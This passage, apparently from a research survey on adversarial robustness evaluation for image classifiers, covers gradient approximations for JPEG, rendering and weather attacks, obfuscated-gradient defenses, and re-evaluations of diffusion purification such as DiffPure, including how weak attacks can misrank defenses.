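Reich also compared the plain straight-through estimator with a version that uses real rounding for the picture and the cubic for the gradient. The table lists their accuracies at a budget of 3 as 25.30% and 7.22%, but Reich elsewhere reports 7.22% for a budget of 9. At a budget of 3, the cubic version left 15.02%. The 25.30% does seem to belong to a budget of 3, because it nearly matches the linear stand-in's 25.69%. This match is expected, because a sign-based attack ignores constant factors, so a slope of 0.1 everywhere should work about as well as a slope of 1. If 25.30% is the right figure for that budget, the straight-through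 estimator's gap was at least 10 points larger than the cubic version's.

A differentiable stand-in for JPEG can also go wrong in steps other than rounding coefficients. At quality 1, JPEG multiplies its standard quantization table by 50, which would turn an entry of 16 into 800, but the standard caps entries at 255. Shin and Song's stand-in has no cap, so at this setting it rounds far more coarsely than the real codec. Reich added the cap, along with the missing rounding of the table and clipping of the pixels, each with a usable gradient. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of this work, reports an average improvement of 3.47 dB over the best earlier stand-in, and 9.51 dB at strong compression.

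The attack gained much less. Averaged over all quality settings, it reduced accuracy to 14.39% with Reich's version and 15.11% with Shin and Song's. At qualities 1 to 10, it reduced accuracy to 7.97% and 8.98%, respectively. Shin and Song's older approximation was therefore good enough for most quality settings, and the choice of slope mattered far more than the details it left out.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses the straight-through estimator to alter people's photographs so that image generators can't learn to make deepfakes from them. The alterations have to survive compression. The paper calls this use of the estimator throughout JPEG new for adversarial examples, but Reich had tested it in 2023, and it did clearly worse than the cubic. The comparison may not carry over from classifiers to image generators, but trying the cubic would take only a small change to the code.

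### Rendering

A renderer computes a picture from a description of a scene, which includes the shape and pose of each object, its material, the lights and the camera. An attack can search over any of these. Adjusting some of them, such as the brightness of a lamp, changes the picture smoothly. Moving an object or the camera is harder to optimize, because it changes which surface each pixel shows.

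A basic renderer follows a line of sight through the center of each pixel and gives the pixel the color of the first surface the line meets. Consider a single row of pixels with centers at 10.5, 11.5 and so on. An object of brightness 0.8 covers everything to the left of a point p, and the background has brightness 0.2. As p moves from 10.6 to 11.4, the edge passes no pixel center and the picture doesn't change. When p passes 11.5, one pixel jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. As with rounding, the derivative with respect to p is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so a gradient-based attack can't use it to adjust p.

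If each pixel instead shows the average brightness over its whole width, the jump disappears. For a row of width W, with object brightness c and background brightness b, the total brightness is

B(p) = ∫₀ᵖ c(u, p) du + ∫ₚᵂ b(u) du

and its derivative is

∫₀ᵖ ∂c/∂p du + c(p, p) − b(p)

The integral is the change in shading on the object itself, and the other two terms come from the moving edge. Backpropagation through the basic renderer computes only the integral. In the example the shading doesn't change, so backpropagation misses the whole slope of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

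*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) built a renderer with exact derivatives that ignore changes in visibility, on the grounds that these don't matter for infinitesimal perturbations. This is reasonable for its attacks, which change lighting and the shape of surfaces. Turning up a light, for example, doesn't move an object's outline. The argument is much weaker for an attack that rotates an object by 40°, because most of the change in the image comes from outlines moving and new surfaces coming into view.

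Even when a renderer handles edges correctly, the gradient at the current pose contains no information about surfaces that the camera can't see. If a model would mistake the underside of a bus for something else, the gradient can't guide a search that starts from the side view toward that error until some of the underside is visible.

*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) compared attacks on pixels with attacks on the scene, using a differentiable renderer. The scene attacks could change the surface normals (the direction each small piece of surface faces), the lighting and the material. They succeeded less often than the pixel attacks, and the successful changes were often large enough to notice. Changing all three together worked best. Changing only the surface normals worked better than changing only the lighting or only the material, which the paper attributes to lighting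 and material affecting many pixels at once.

A lower success rate doesn't show that these searches were weak. A pixel attack can change each pixel separately, while a change of lighting has to affect the whole object consistently. Lighting can therefore produce fewer pictures, and even a perfect search would probably succeed less often. The paper also took altered pictures that already fooled the model and looked for scenes that would render to roughly the same picture. It rarely found any. It attributes this to the physics of the scene, but limits the claim to "the current optimization method and rendering model." A brute-force search over a few lighting parameters could help show whether the physics or a weak search explains the failures, at least for lighting.

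### Searching a scene without its gradient

Finite differences replace the derivative with a comparison of two nearby scenes. For latent variable i, the estimate is

gᵢ = [L(δ + h·eᵢ) − L(δ − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small distance and eᵢ changes only that variable. This works with any renderer, including commercial ones that offer no gradients.

The choice of h matters because of the staircase. In the row of pixels above, at p = 11, an estimate with h = 0.1 compares the pictures at 10.9 and 11.1, which are identical, and returns zero. With h = 1, the edge passes two pixel centers, total brightness changes by 1.2, and the estimate is 1.2/2 = 0.6, which is correct. So h has to be large enough to move outlines by about a pixel. When an object turns within the picture plane, a point 100 pixels from the center moves one pixel for every 0.57°. An evaluator who uses a tiny h, as numerical textbooks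 often advise for smooth functions, may get a gradient of zero and conclude that the model is robust to pose.

Each step needs two renderings and two runs of the classifier for each latent variable. Six variables describe an object's position and orientation, so 100 steps need 1,200 renderings. The warp field in ImageNet-UA's Elastic attack would need 200,704 renderings for a single step.

Evolutionary search tries random variations of the current scene and moves toward those with a higher loss. One simple form draws n random directions u, with normally distributed entries, and averages

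[L(δ + σu) − L(δ − σu)] / 2σ · u

This estimates the slope of the loss averaged over a neighborhood whose width is set by σ. The averaging removes jumps much smaller than σ and narrow local maxima.

The gradient estimate gets worse as the number of latent variables, d, grows. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and an estimate from n pairs of trials is about √(n/(n + d)). With 100 pairs, this is 0.97 for the six numbers of a pose and 0.03 for the 100,352 numbers of the warp field. Evolutionary search therefore suits poses and camera angles but is very slow for warps.

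Plain random search is even simpler and doesn't depend on the starting point. It did at least as well as gradient search in the rotation tests of Engstrom and colleagues and the runway tests of Theau and Ducoffe. Those tests rotated and shifted flat pictures or rolled a camera. Turning a solid object is harder because it brings hidden surfaces into view, which should, if anything, make gradient search over full 3D poses less reliable.

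An evaluator can search viewpoint alone exhaustively. A camera at a fixed distance that always points at the object has only two angles, and a grid with 3° spacing over the whole sphere takes 120 × 60 = 7,200 renderings. Adding position and roll makes a fine grid impractical, since even five values for each of the six parameters give 15,625 combinations. In that case, an evaluator can use a coarse or random search to find the worst regions and refine the best candidates with finite differences.

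### Snow, fog and noise

Programs that draw artificial weather usually rely on random numbers. A designer turns such a program into a gradient attack by replacing some of the random numbers with latent variables and making the picture change smoothly as those variables change.

Fog, for example, can be generated with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts with values at the corners of a grid, sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbors plus a random offset, and repeats this at finer scales with smaller offsets. Because the offsets are added, the derivative of the fog with respect to each one is constant. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues let the search choose the algorithm's parameters so that it could place the fog where it does the most harm. One of the extra attacks in the 2023 version similarly optimizes the small vectors that generate Perlin noise, a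 common way to draw natural-looking textures.

Snow and Gabor start from a grid z that is almost entirely zero. A filter k then turns each nonzero entry into a flake or a patch of stripes. In simplified form, the altered picture is

x′ = x + k ∗ z

where ∗ stands for applying the filter at every point. The effect is again linear in the entries of z. Moving a flake, however, means setting one entry to zero and another to a positive value, and the attack can't do that by small steps if it only adjusts entries that were nonzero at the start.

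Designers can also keep a problematic operation out of the gradient computation. ImageNet-UA's Edge and Texture attacks use the Canny edge detector, which labels each pixel as edge or non-edge. That labeling has no useful derivative, but the attacks run the detector on the original picture, so its output is fixed before the search begins. The search changes only the color or whiteness of the pixels.

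These solutions differ in how much of the effect they optimize. In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues optimized the intensity and direction of the snow, and properties of the Gabor stripes such as orientation and bandwidth. In the 2023 version, Snow optimizes only the intensities of the flakes, and Gabor optimizes only the entries of the sparse grid. Several other attacks also set part of the layout randomly. Polkadot places the centers of its circles at random and optimizes their sizes, and Kaleidoscope does not optimize the shape or position of its polygons.

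A fixed layout makes the perturbation set smaller, which can raise the score even if the search is perfect. Write S_fixed for the pictures an attack can produce with one layout of flakes and S_all for those it could produce with any layout. Every picture in S_fixed is also in S_all, so

measured accuracy ≥ true accuracy over S_fixed ≥ true accuracy over S_all

The first difference is the optimization gap. The second is not a fault in the search at all.

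Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly before snow is added. With the flakes in their original places, some choice of intensities would fool the model on 30 of the pictures. If the flakes could also move, the number would be 55. The search finds only 24 of the 30, so measured accuracy is 76%, while true accuracy is 70% for the fixed layout and 45% for snow in general. A better search over intensities could lower the measured score by at most 6 points. The other 25 points depend on the layout, so extra search steps can't remove them.

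An evaluator can recover some of those points by running the attack with several random layouts and counting a picture as fooled if any of them works. Unlike an ordinary restart, this enlarges the set as well as improving the search, so scores with one layout and with ten measure robustness to different sets. Letting the flakes slide would also enlarge the set, but it would help less than one might expect, because the gradient for a flake's position depends only on the pixels the flake currently touches. If a flake is 5 pixels wide and the sensitive part of the picture is 40 pixels away, the gradient doesn't reflect what would happen if the flake moved there.

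Random layouts can greatly reduce accuracy without any search. When Kaufmann and colleagues left the latent variables at random values, a standard ResNet-50 had 6.3% accuracy under Kaleidoscope and 74.8% under Snow. They also ran full attacks on the ResNet-50 to see whether the altered pictures would fool other networks. The table compares the ResNet-50's accuracy in these tests, which used 1,000 pictures, with its accuracy in the main benchmark, in percent.

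| Attack | Random latent variables | After the search, transfer test | After the search, main benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 55.7 | 30.8 | 6.3 |
| Gabor | 47.7 | 30.4 | 0.9 |
| Elastic | 62.8 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Pixel | 74.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Snow | 74.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| JPEG | 74.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The mean of the eight scores is 13.2 in the transfer test and 1.6 in the main benchmark. The sampling error for 1,000 pictures is at most about 1.5 points, too small to explain the Gabor and Wood results. Kaufmann and colleagues list no separate settings for the transfer test, and they use plain "UA2" to mean the medium budgets. If both tests used those budgets, the search in the transfer test inflated the model's robustness score for Gabor noise by at least 29.5 points, even though the attack is fully differentiable. If the transfer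 test used smaller budgets, some or all of the difference comes from the smaller perturbation set.

The same question applies to Fog. For the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues trained networks against each attack and recorded the best accuracy at each budget. Raising the Fog budget from 2,048 to 8,192 lowered that accuracy only from 68.4% to 64.7%, while raising the JPEG budget by the same factor, from 0.5 to 2, lowered it from 72.8% to 1.1%. Perhaps thicker fog adds few new ways to fool a network that has trained on fog, or the search makes poor use of the larger budget. Rendering many random fogs at the larger budget would take little compute as a first test. If they fool the network on pictures where the gradient search failed, the search makes poor use of the budget. If they don't, the question stays open, because random fog is a weak attack too.

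## Defenses that block the gradient for every attack

Every gradient-based attack, whether it warps a picture, adds snow or recompresses it, relies on the defended model's gradient, which measures how changes to the pixels affect the loss. If a defense makes that gradient zero, random or misleading, all of these attacks fail, and the model looks robust even to attack types that its developers never considered.

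Suppose someone adds a step to the standard ResNet-50 that rounds every pixel to the nearest of 256 brightness levels. The rounding changes almost no predictions, but it blocks the gradient, so every attack's search stays at its starting point. UA2 would rise from 1.6 to about 55, the network's score when the attacks' latent variables are not optimized. The network would score about twice as high as the best model in the benchmark without being any more robust.

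### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for obstruction that follows from a defense's design. They distinguish three classes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defense contains a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defense alters the picture or the network at random.
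- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense passes the picture through a network many times, so that the chain rule multiplies many slopes together. If each of 100 passes shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it is left.

For shattered gradients, Athalye and his coauthors use surrogate gradients, which they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many defenses return a picture close to the one they receive, so the simplest surrogate is the identity gradient, a slope of 1. For vanishing and exploding gradients, they search only among pictures that the defense should leave unchanged, which removes the repeated passes from the gradient calculation.

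For random defenses, they average. If t is a random transformation of the picture, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

so the average gradient over many runs approaches the gradient of the model's average output. This is known as expectation over transformation (EOT), and the number of runs matters a great deal. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 0.1, and single-run estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. One run gets the sign right 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The average of 20 runs gets it right 67% of the time, and the average of 128 runs 87%.

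Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were reported to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them obstructed the gradient, and corrected attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up. The table lists four of the seven, all under Lp attacks.

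| Defense | Obstruction | Claimed accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels as rows of zeros and ones), with adversarial training | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | shattered, partly random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

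Thermometer encoding reduced robustness, since adversarial training alone reached about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The attack succeeded on only 45% of digits against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one its generator can produce.

### Why DiffPure looked robust to unseen attacks

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean pictures before classifying them. Their defense, DiffPure, first mixes the incoming picture x with random noise n:

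x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

The setting t\* determines how much noise to add. The noise should drown out the attacker's small changes but leave enough of the picture for the diffusion model to rebuild it. At t\* = 0.1, a typical value for CIFAR-10, the weights on the image and the noise are about 0.95 and 0.32 with the usual noise schedule. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

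DiffPure's diffusion model learns from ordinary pictures, and neither it nor the classifier trains on attacks. Every attack is therefore held out, which Nie and his coauthors presented as the method's main advantage over adversarial training. They tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against two Lp attacks and StAdv, the smooth warp attack of Xiao and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| ResNet-50 defended by | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv, 0.05 |
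|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L∞ | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure even did slightly better against warps than the model that had trained on them. Nie and colleagues also proved that adding noise can only bring the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones, whatever the attack, which seemed to support the result. But the proof covers only the noise stage, so it doesn't rule out an alteration that survives the noise and then steers the diffusion model, itself a neural network, toward a misleading picture.

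The three scores for DiffPure also depend on how the attacks obtained their gradients. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and his coauthors instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backward and needs a constant amount of memory. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice the numerical solver limits its accuracy.

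### Correcting the gradient

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested the adjoint method by replacing it while keeping the attack the same. Their replacement removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. The shortened process still only approximates the defense's gradient, and *ADBM* (2024) lowered accuracy further by using the full gradient. For DiffPure with a larger classifier, it reports 45.83% accuracy, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and 71.29% in the original DiffPure paper.

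Evaluators can compute the full gradient exactly with checkpointing, if the code is correct. This technique saves only the partly cleaned picture after each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found several faults in earlier implementations. Some averaged over too few random runs. A rounding error in a common software library could make the backward pass recompute steps with slightly different time values from those in the forward pass. Code for "guided" purifiers, which steer the denoising toward the original input, ignored the gradient that flows through the guidance.

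That last fault invalidated the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The missing path was the only one from the input to the loss, so the attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. Restoring the path lowered MimicDiffusion's L∞ accuracy from the reported 92.67% to 25.78%, even when the defense took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

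The most recent re-evaluation, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026), also covers an energy-based purifier, which moves an image in 1,500 small random steps toward images to which its model assigns higher probability. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps, so earlier evaluators relied on BPDA. Checkpointing kept memory use constant and about doubled the running time.

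The table lists comparisons in which mainly the gradient changed. All use L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. GDMP is a guided purifier.

| Source | Defense | First gradient | Accuracy | Better gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | adjoint | 74.38% | shortened process | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | shortened process | 24.06% |
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure, vote of 10 | BPDA | 72.27% | exact | 39.45% |
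| Kassis and colleagues | GDMP, vote of 10 | BPDA | 53.52% | exact | 16.80% |
| Du and colleagues | DiffPure, 50 purifications | BPDA | 86.08% | exact | 41.76% |
| Du and colleagues | Energy-based, 50 purifications | BPDA | 49.80% | exact | 6.08% |

BPDA, which assumes a slope of 1 because a purifier returns a picture close to its input, does badly throughout. The purifier erases small alterations to keep its output close to a natural picture, so its output barely responds to them. The identity gradient therefore favors changes that the purifier will remove. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also lists this approximation as ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

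### One purification or many

DiffPure adds fresh noise each time it runs, so the same altered picture can fool it on one run and not on the next. If an alteration works on 30% of purifications, a single test will count the picture as surviving the attack 70% of the time. If the defense takes a majority vote over eleven purifications, it answers correctly 92% of the time. If one error in eleven counts as a success for the attack, the picture survives only 2% of the time. These figures measure different things, so a drop from one to another isn't an optimization gap.

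The most dramatic figure in *DiffBreak* is DiffPure's 17.19% accuracy under exact gradients, which counts a picture as wrong if any of ten purifications leads to an error. With a majority vote over the ten, accuracy was 39.45%. The lower figure is the relevant one if an attacker can resubmit a picture until it gets through, as a spammer can. Comparing it with the 70% in the original paper is unfair, because that figure came from single purifications.

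A random defense can also make the measured score too low, because a search that stops at the first wrong answer may have found only an unlucky draw of the noise. Du and colleagues retested saved pictures from an earlier attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), with 50 purifications each, and measured 61.57% accuracy for DiffPure, where *DiffAttack* had reported 46.88%. Measured accuracy is an upper bound only if the evaluator decides in advance what counts as the model's answer, such as the majority vote, and estimates that answer with enough runs. On one set of 60 pictures, three repetitions of the same attack gave accuracies between 48% and 58% with one purification per picture, and between 55% and 58% with 50.

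Researchers also disagree about whether averaging gradients is the right remedy. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that a global average misdirects the search and that an attack should concentrate on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and his coauthors reran that attack with their repaired gradients. Against DiffPure, it left 38.28% accuracy under majority vote, compared with 39.45% for plain averaging, a difference of three images out of 256. Against GDMP, it was clearly weaker than plain averaging, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.80%. On this evidence, plain averaging is adequate once the gradient code is correct.

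### Attacks outside the Lp family

The corrections so far all concern L∞, but DiffPure's claim was about unseen threats in general. The best evidence on that claim is a low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues, which makes smooth changes across many neighboring pixels. Its budget limits LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look. The researchers expected smooth changes to survive the noise DiffPure adds better than the pixel-by-pixel changes of an Lp attack.

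Under LPIPS-limited attacks, even with majority vote, DiffPure kept 2.73% and 3.13% accuracy with two CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.00% with three ImageNet classifiers. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier left 0.78% accuracy. If the LPIPS limit keeps the alterations as inconspicuous as intended, DiffPure is not robust to unseen attack types in general.

We can't tell from these results how much of the 55.0% under StAdv was optimization gap, because the low-frequency attack searches a different perturbation set. Kassis and his coauthors tried StAdv but report only that it failed to produce inconspicuous alterations under majority vote. The 55.0% came from the same adjoint gradient that inflated the L∞ score by more than 20 points, so it is weak evidence of true robust accuracy. The direct test would be to rerun StAdv at its original budget of 0.05 with exact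 gradients and the same single-purification rule.

### Random transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) puts each image through a random series of blurs, crops, color shifts, compressions and other changes before classifying it. Some of these changes have no useful derivative, so the BaRT paper trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and took the gradient through the imitations.

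Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, checked whether that gradient was good enough for evaluating the defense. The original code and weights were not available for release, so they rebuilt BaRT. They attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

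| Gradient | All 26 transformations | The 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Trained imitations (BPDA) | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.24 | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06 |

When the defense used only differentiable transformations, attacking through the imitations inflated the score by at least 39 points. Treating the transformations as if they did nothing gave a better attack. Each pixel in an imitation's output depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so the imitation can't reproduce a crop of a 224 × 224 picture, which can move content much farther. The imitations were also trained on unmodified pictures, but during an attack they receive pictures that other transformations have already changed. Because the attack multiplies the gradients of all the transformations in the series, one bad gradient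 can make the whole product wrong.

If a crop moves a dog's eye by 40 pixels, the identity approximation assigns the eye's gradient to where the eye ended up instead of where it started. BPDA with the identity can therefore work well on JPEG compression, which leaves everything in place, and poorly on BaRT. Even the 25.24% was measured with a poor approximation for the transformations that remained non-differentiable, so it too may be well above the true figure.

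Exact gradients were not enough either. Sitawarin and his coauthors built a defense using only differentiable transformations and tuned it to be as robust as they could. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 70.79% under the standard attack with averaged gradients, but 6.34% under an improved attack. The remaining problem was noise in the gradient. The defense averages its predictions over several transformed copies of the input, whereas the standard attack computes a loss for each copy and averages the losses. Averaging the class scores before computing the loss gave less noisy gradients, and an optimizer that smooths its direction over many steps helped further. Even so, the attack needed more than a thousand steps to level off. On CIFAR-10, the same improvements lowered accuracy only from 33.83% to 29.91%, so the standard attack was nearly adequate there.

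AutoAttack did worse than the standard attack on both datasets, leaving accuracy at 85.46% on Imagenette and 61.13% on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which suits a deterministic model. Lee and Kim found the same weakness on DiffPure, whose accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with averaging. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which introduces another purifier, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses but still uses it, with full gradients, so that its scores are comparable with those of adversarial training. This is a poor reason to use AutoAttack, because it is known to be weaker against diffusion defenses than against adversarially trained models.

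### What defenders say in reply

Some defenders argue that the stronger attack takes too much compute. Those who proposed random resizing and padding dismissed an attack averaged over many random draws as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and his coauthors ran one and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They also point out that if breaking one defense takes one second and breaking another takes ten, the second is no more robust. I agree in principle, but compute does limit what evaluators can measure.

 

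*Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack that took about 2,000 GPU hours and used a model trained to imitate a diffusion purifier. An attack with exact gradients on a weaker purifier, with only nine denoising steps, took two days on two GPUs and reduced accuracy on 64 correctly classified pictures to 14.1%. Even with 256 pictures, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3 points, so differences of a point or two between purifiers mean little.

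An attacker can't know which random numbers a defense will draw, but only needs an alteration that works for most draws. Against random resizing and padding, the corrected attack succeeded even when an alteration had to fool the model ten times out of ten. In DiffPure's own tests, accuracy was 70.64% with random denoising and 39.86% with a deterministic version. Lee and Kim's correction lowered the random version to 46.84%, which removes most of its lead. Some of the benefit of randomness may be real, but much of it came from disrupting the attacker's search.

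Keeping the defense itself secret offers limited protection too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that L∞ perturbations built against one purifier fooled other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, at a budget of 4/255 and without access to their gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured the effect of secrecy for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, it was 39.6% and 12.1%.

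The best argument for purification is that some robustness remains after the attacks are corrected. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has 0% accuracy under these L∞ attacks, while DiffPure keeps more than 40%. Its L2 score has held up better. At a budget of 0.5, attacks with exact gradients left 70.00% accuracy with a single purification, compared with 78.58% in the original paper. These figures are still upper bounds, and they no longer put purification ahead of adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's PGD tests, a leading adversarially trained classifier kept 66.01%, while their own improved purifier kept 55.82%. Nie and his coauthors had reported that combining the two defenses improved robustness, but under attacks with the better gradient, putting a purifier in front of one adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

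## Whether a weak attack still ranks defenses correctly

Even if robustness scores are too high, they might still put defenses in the right order. An evaluator who relies on this reasons as follows:

1. Models A and B faced the same attack, with the same budget and settings.
2. A kept higher accuracy than B.
3. So A is more robust to this attack type, and its training generalizes better.

Each measured score is the true robust accuracy plus the optimization gap, so

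measured_A − measured_B = (true_A − true_B) + (gap_A − gap_B)

Defense A's measured lead over defense B equals its true lead only if the attack inflates both robustness scores by the same amount. Using the same attack on both doesn't ensure this, because the inflation depends on each model's loss surface as well as on the attack's settings.

A weak attack can rank two models correctly even if it overstates their robustness by different amounts. Suppose A scores higher than B. B's true robustness can't exceed its measured score, so A is truly ahead whenever the gap between A's measured and true robustness is smaller than its measured lead. If A scores 50% and B scores 40%, the order can be wrong only if A's gap is at least 10 points. An evaluator with spare computing time should therefore use it to attack the higher-scoring model.

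### Reversals in the rotation study

Engstrom and colleagues also ran their searches on models that were adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations but not against rotations. The table compares these models with the standard ones, in percent.

| Model | Unattacked | One random try | 200 gradient steps | Ten random tries | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
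| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |

On CIFAR-10, the standard model scores 29.45 points higher than the L∞-trained model under the gradient search, but 3.22 points lower under the grid search. The ranking reverses because switching from the gradient search to the grid search lowers the standard model's score by 59.89 points and the L∞-trained model's by only 27.22. The ranking also reverses on MNIST, where the L∞-trained model scores 1.39 points higher than the standard model under the gradient search and 24.82 points lower under the grid search.

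A finer grid might reverse the order of 2.80% and 6.02%, but the standard CIFAR-10 model's true lead can't be more than 2.80 points, so the 29.45-point lead from the gradient search is wrong either way.

A stronger search doesn't always rank models more accurately. On MNIST, one random try ranks the two models in the same order as the grid, but the gradient search, which fools both models far more often, reverses that order. Ten random tries get the order right on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the standard model still scores 0.75 points higher.

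Weak searches ranked most pairs of models in this study correctly. Engstrom and colleagues compared four or five models on each dataset, 22 pairs in total. The gradient search orders 17 of them the same way as the grid, and ten random tries do so for 21. Two of the gradient search's five reversals are between models trained on slightly different ranges of random rotations, whose gradient scores are less than half a point apart. The other three involve an L∞-trained model. The ranking is therefore least reliable when the models had different kinds of training, as they usually do when someone tests a new defense against an old one.

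### Why weak attacks favor accurate models

An attack can rank two models wrongly even if it works equally well on both. Let c be a model's accuracy on unaltered pictures and t its true robust accuracy. The difference, c − t, is the share of pictures that the model gets right but that some allowed alteration would fool. If the attack succeeds on a fraction q of these vulnerable pictures, then

measured = c − q(c − t) = (1 − q)c + qt

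The measured score is a weighted average of clean accuracy and true robust accuracy. An attack that never succeeds (q = 0) ranks models by clean accuracy alone. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a weak attack biases the ranking against adversarially trained models.

Kaufmann and colleagues scored six ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-UA before and after optimizing the latent variables. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup train models on distorted or blended pictures without an attack. The last column is the error (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of random corruptions such as noise and blur.

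| Training | UA2 before optimization | UA2 after | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 3.0 | 61.1 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 4.8 | 69.2 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 | 65.7 |
| Standard | 55.2 | 1.6 | 76.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 43.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 40.6 | 10.0 | 85.1 |

All four models without adversarial training are ahead of the two with it before the attack is optimized, and behind them afterward. The standard model goes from 12.0 points ahead of the L2-trained one to 12.3 points behind.

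The difference in clean accuracy, which is 76.1% for the standard model and 56.1% for the L2-trained one, can explain this reversal. If we treat the optimized scores as the true ones, the unoptimized attacks succeeded on 28% of the standard model's vulnerable pictures and 31% of the L2-trained model's, so they worked about equally well on both. By the formula above, an attack that works equally well on these two models must succeed on more than 62% of their vulnerable pictures to rank them correctly.

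The rotation results have a second cause, which is that the gradient search worked better on one model than on the other. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 33% of the standard model's vulnerable pictures and 63% of the L∞-trained model's. On MNIST, it succeeded on 27% and 18%, respectively. The two MNIST models had almost the same clean accuracy, so the difference in search success explains nearly all of the MNIST reversal.

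The unoptimized ranking is still informative, since it largely agrees with the ranking on ImageNet-C. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the change in order under optimization to a change from average-case to worst-case robustness. A search that stops partway therefore measures a mixture of the two, which can differ from model to model.

### Dividing by a reference score

The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA did not use plain accuracy. Kang and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by a reference, to make easy and hard attacks comparable. For an attack A and a model M, their Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness is

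UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

The sums run over six budgets. ATA is the best accuracy at each budget among models trained against A. The same search measures both accuracies, so one might expect its errors to cancel.

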